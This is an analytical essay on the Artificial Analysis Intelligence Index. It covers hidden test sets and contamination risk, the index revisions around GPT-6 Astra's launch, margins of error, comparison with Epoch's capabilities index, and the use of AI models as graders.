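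To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send its hidden questions to servers run by the lab or its cloud partner. Whoever runs those servers could keep a copy of the questions, even if they came from an anonymous account. Keeping the questions secret therefore depends on the lab's terms for handling customer data and on whether the lab follows them. With an open-weights model, Artificial Analysis can avoid this problem by running a downloaded copy on its own machines. Hidden tests might therefore give closed labs an advantage if any of them trained on the questions they received.

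Keeping a test's contents secret mainly prevents memorisation. It does not prevent benchmaxxing, because Artificial Analysis publicly describes what each test involves, and a lab or data supplier can still produce similar tasks.

Outsiders can rerun only the public tests, which now make up 40% of the index. For the rest, readers have to trust Artificial Analysis and the companies that built some of the tests.

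The factual test AA-Omniscience partly addresses this problem. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its questions, which outsiders can run themselves. For the edition in version 5, it adjusted the sample so that models performed about equally well on the public and private sets. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest contamination.

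### Why open-weights models fell behind in version 5

A result from version 5 looks like evidence of benchmaxxing. The best open-weights model was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 but 12 points behind in version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

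In the results that the company published with version 5, the gap for open-weights models was not widest on the private tests. It should have been widest there if labs had tuned those models to public tests.

| Test | Private? | Best closed model | Open-weights model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 29 |
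| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | 18 |

The second column is inferred from the weights, since the five tests that the company has described as private or held-out add up to exactly 60% of the total weight. The two widest gaps are on public tests. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and its lead over Kimi on that test and HLE-Diamond accounts for about 6.9 of the 12 points.

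The kinds of task also changed. Artificial Analysis moved 30% of version 4.3's total weight away from public tests of office work, scientific programming and long documents, giving half to FrontierCode, a private test, and half to Terminal-Bench-Science, a public one. Open-weights models may have lost ground because they are worse at scientific research, regardless of whether the questions were public.

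Scores on HLE-Diamond are especially hard to explain by benchmaxxing. The test is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was already in the index in January, so labs had plenty of time to prepare for it. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test knowledge, and smaller or cheaper models may know less.

Kimi's results on the two command-line tests fit the suspicion better. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, beating every closed model. That test is the latest in a series that has been in the index since at least January. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index, Kimi scored about half as high as the leader. Training hard for the familiar series would produce results like these, but so would being good with a command line and poor at science. Kimi's low score on CritPt favours the second explanation.

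## Whether one number can rank models: the GPT-6 Astra dispute

Changing the tests can also reorder the models, even if the models stay the same. This happened in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis released two new versions of the Intelligence Index within days of OpenAI launching GPT-6 Astra. Astra went from five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to level with it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported near-perfect scores on several hard benchmarks, including 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath. But on version 4.1.1 of the index, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis ranked it eighth. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* records Artificial Analysis's first assessment, that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol "for similar performance"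 but that its higher prices outweighed the saving.

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable's lead over Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 55 | 51 | 57 | 2 |
| 4.3 (7 September) | 53 | 47 | 53 | 0 |

All three scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra lost only 8 points, while Fable lost 13 and Sol lost 14.

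On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra shared first place at about 40% of Fable's cost. The article looks like a rewrite of the earlier text, because it repeats the sentence on pricing almost word for word. It does not mention the score of 61. A reader who remembered the first verdict would have had to check the version history to learn why the company reversed it.

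### What the new versions changed

Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, the business-project test, with a weight of 15%, and GDP.pdf, the long-document test, with a weight of 10%. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the best models already scored near the maximum.

Artificial Analysis also fixed faults in its grading. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the grader had failed any program that ran longer than 60 seconds, even if the code was correct. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers. It also corrected errors in the answer key for AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.

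Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and τ³-Banking, in which models handle requests from bank customers, with AutomationBench-AA.

Astra benefited partly because tests that had lowered its score now counted for less. In version 4.1.1, GDPval-AA (office work) and τ³-Banking made up the agents category, which had 34% of the total weight. Version 4.2 cut their combined weight to 15%. On GDPval-AA, Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points below Sol's, which means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable, so it may have done less work on each one. Users noticed at the time that Astra also trailed Sol by 51 to 58 on the company's separate Agentic Index. If that index used the same tests as the agents category, the deficit would have cost Astra about 2.4 points in the main ranking.

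Among the new tests, Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2% to Fable's 26.2%, a lead worth 0.7 points in the index. But Fable led AA-Briefcase, the new test with the most weight in the index.

In version 4.3, Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 52.0%. The test has a weight of 10%, so Astra's 7.1-point lead contributed only 0.7 points to the difference between their totals. That alone doesn't explain why Fable's two-point overall lead disappeared, but the effect of replacing a test also depends on how the models did on the old one. The two replacements together carried 15% of the weight, so to move the gap by two points, Astra must have gained an average of about 13 points on Fable when the tests changed. This figure is rough because the published totals are rounded and the company also changed how it sent images to models in GDP.pdf.

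### Whether the company corrected the index or fitted it to expectations

Artificial Analysis described versions 4.2 and 4.3 as parts of version 5 that it had released early. When it announced version 4.2, it wrote that it had been building version 5 for months and that models were now improving too quickly for it to hold updates back any longer. It later added that each change in the two versions "stands on its own merits".

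Much of this is credible. AA-Briefcase has thousands of source files, so nobody could have built it in the day or so after Astra's release. All four tests that the company added in September stayed in version 5. Marking correct code as wrong is a fault whichever model it hurts. GPQA Diamond had stopped separating the best models. If the company had wanted to favour Anthropic, as a Reddit user had alleged about version 4.1.1, it would have been unlikely to remove Fable's lead.

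Critics on developer forums objected mainly to the timing of the new index. Some agreed that the old index was wrong about Astra but thought the company had rushed out a new one because the result was embarrassing. One user said the update would have looked better if it had come before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra.

The choice of tests gives this suspicion some support. OpenAI's launch announcement featured charts for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, the two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis adopted in version 4.3 of its index, and for Terminal-Bench-Science, which joined in version 5. A lab naturally advertises the benchmarks on which its new model does well, so adopting them was likely to help Astra. But they were also among the newest hard tests available, which would be a good reason for both companies to use them.

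One defender replied that scientists often revise an experiment after a strange result, because the result can expose a fault in the design. This is true, but checking only the strange results creates a bias, because a fault that produces the expected ranking could go unnoticed for months. Artificial Analysis may have found the SciCode fault in a routine check, or it may have gone looking because Astra's score seemed too low. The correction was right in either case, but the second would leave more doubt about whether plausible scores also contained faults.

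Some users proposed a fixed schedule for updates, so that the company could not choose when to make them. It has updated the index irregularly in the past. Version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025, and the company began four numbered versions in September 2026. The drawback of a strict schedule is that a saturated test would stay in the index until the next date. The company could avoid most of this drawback by correcting marking errors at once, changing the tests only on announced dates, and publishing scores from the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

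### What the margin of error leaves out

Artificial Analysis puts the index's margin of error at about one point either way, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. The margin measures how much the total score varies because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Under version 4.1.1, Fable led Astra by five points, so repeating the same tests would almost certainly have produced the same order.

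The margin, which would be better called a margin of repeatability, shows how precisely the company has measured performance on these particular tasks. Readers usually want to know how a model will do on other tasks, but the margin does not cover the choice of tests, which moved the gap from five points to zero in less than a week.

Even within one test, the choice of tasks can affect the result. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points amounted to fewer than five of them. The company runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but a different set of 66 tasks could still produce a different lead.

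If the tasks in each version 5 test are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a rough calculation suggests that a different sample could shift a model's total by up to about three points either way. This excludes AA-Briefcase, whose Elo ratings don't fit the calculation. Part of the error cancels out when two models are compared, because a harder set of tasks lowers both scores, but the error is still reason to treat a lead of one or two points as close to a tie.

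The weights can decide a close contest too. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led Astra by 58 to 57. Opus was four points ahead on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and Astra four points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%), with each test weighted at 15%. If Artificial Analysis had given the combined 30% to Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap would have moved by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, enough to overturn a one-point lead. Nobody can prove that one set of weights is correct, because the right balance between programming and scientific research depends on what the reader wants a model for.

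### The comparison with Epoch's index

Epoch AI's own overall ranking, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, offers a partial check. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one capability score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol.

Epoch uses item response theory instead of choosing a weight for each benchmark. The method comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. In Epoch's version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores it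 has, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This method has two advantages over a weighted average. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, so old and new models can be compared on one scale even after the benchmarks change. And a saturated benchmark loses influence without anyone removing it, because models of very different capability all get nearly the same score on it.

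Epoch's result particularly supports the revised Intelligence Index in placing Astra above Sol. Astra led by four points on Epoch's scale, whereas version 4.1.1 of the index had them level. Astra's two-point lead over Fable is less informative. Epoch AI's published 90% confidence intervals for some earlier leading models were about three to five points wide, so a two-point difference is compatible with a tie. The best score on the scale has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so two points represent roughly seven weeks of progress.

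The agreement still does not prove that the revision was right. Users had already remarked that the two indexes were diverging over Astra. If Artificial Analysis changed its tests because other evaluators ranked Astra higher, the agreement would result from that decision and add little independent support for the revision.

The two indexes also measure different mixtures of skills. Lee found that Astra had set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The Intelligence Index had contained no competition mathematics since January, so the mathematical strength behind Astra's lead on Epoch's scale cannot explain why it drew level on the Intelligence Index. Epoch put Fable ahead on software engineering, whereas Terminal-Bench, the command-line test added in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, favoured Astra by seven points. Terminal-Bench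 covers more than programming, which may explain the difference.

### AI models as graders

Some of the scores depend on another AI model's judgments. From January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and later Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the only judge for GDPval-AA, comparing two models' work with the models' names hidden. A judge can still favor its own style when the names are hidden. The founders have said that Gemini 3 Pro showed no such bias, but this is hard to check without the judgments.

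In June the company gave the judging to a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a design it later used for AA-Briefcase. Only one model judges each comparison, so a biased judge affects about a third of them. If the company published each judge's ratings separately, outsiders could see whether, for example, the Google judge ranked Gemini models higher than the other two did.

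The panel covers only 15% of the index in version 5. One OpenAI model grades GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and another grades part of FrontierCode. These four tests make up 45% of the index, a large share to involve graders from one lab whose models are also ranked. Most of this grading checks an answer against a known one or a specific criterion, which reduces the risk of bias because it leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two reports. Artificial Analysis says it chose the HLE-Diamond grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Programs check the remaining 40% of the index without an AI judge.

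AI grading probably didn't cause Astra's low first score. The panel that rated Astra's office work below Sol's included a model from OpenAI, and the drop in the number of turns is a simpler explanation.

### What a tie can hide

Even a perfectly measured average can mislead someone who needs a model for one kind of work. When Astra and Fable were tied at 53, an Artificial Analysis comparison page also scored them by use. Fable led by 58 to 52 in health, by 60 to 57 in strategy and operations, and by one point each in law and finance. Astra did better on command-line tasks and automated workflows, and it cost less than half as much per task.

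Their successors differed even more on a set of real tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's index and three points apart on the Intelligence Index. One organisation's research tasks are a narrow sample, but they show how far results on a particular job can differ from either index's average.

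Artificial Analysis warns in its methodology that the index score "may not apply directly to every use case", though it also calls the index more useful than any other measure for comparing language models. The company publishes separate indexes for subjects such as coding agents and security. These are more relevant to specialists, but they are also averages. For example, Astra beat Sol by 62 to 55 on the Coding Agent Index despite scoring four points lower than Sol on DeepSWE, one of the tests in that index.

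The published weights and individual results are a stronger remedy because readers can use them to calculate their own averages, though only from tests the company has run. A law firm that never writes software can leave out the coding tests, and a critic can check whether a small change in the weights would reverse a ranking.

The company's Progress Index is meant to make scores comparable over time. Without such a scale, a reader who saw Fable 5.1 at 66 in early September and Opus 5.5 at 58 in late October might think that Anthropic's models had got worse. To put old and new results on one scale, an evaluator needs models that have taken both sets of tests. The link depends on that overlap, and it works badly if the new tests reward different skills. Astra gained on Fable and Sol when the tests changed, so a link based on Astra's results would differ from one based on theirs.
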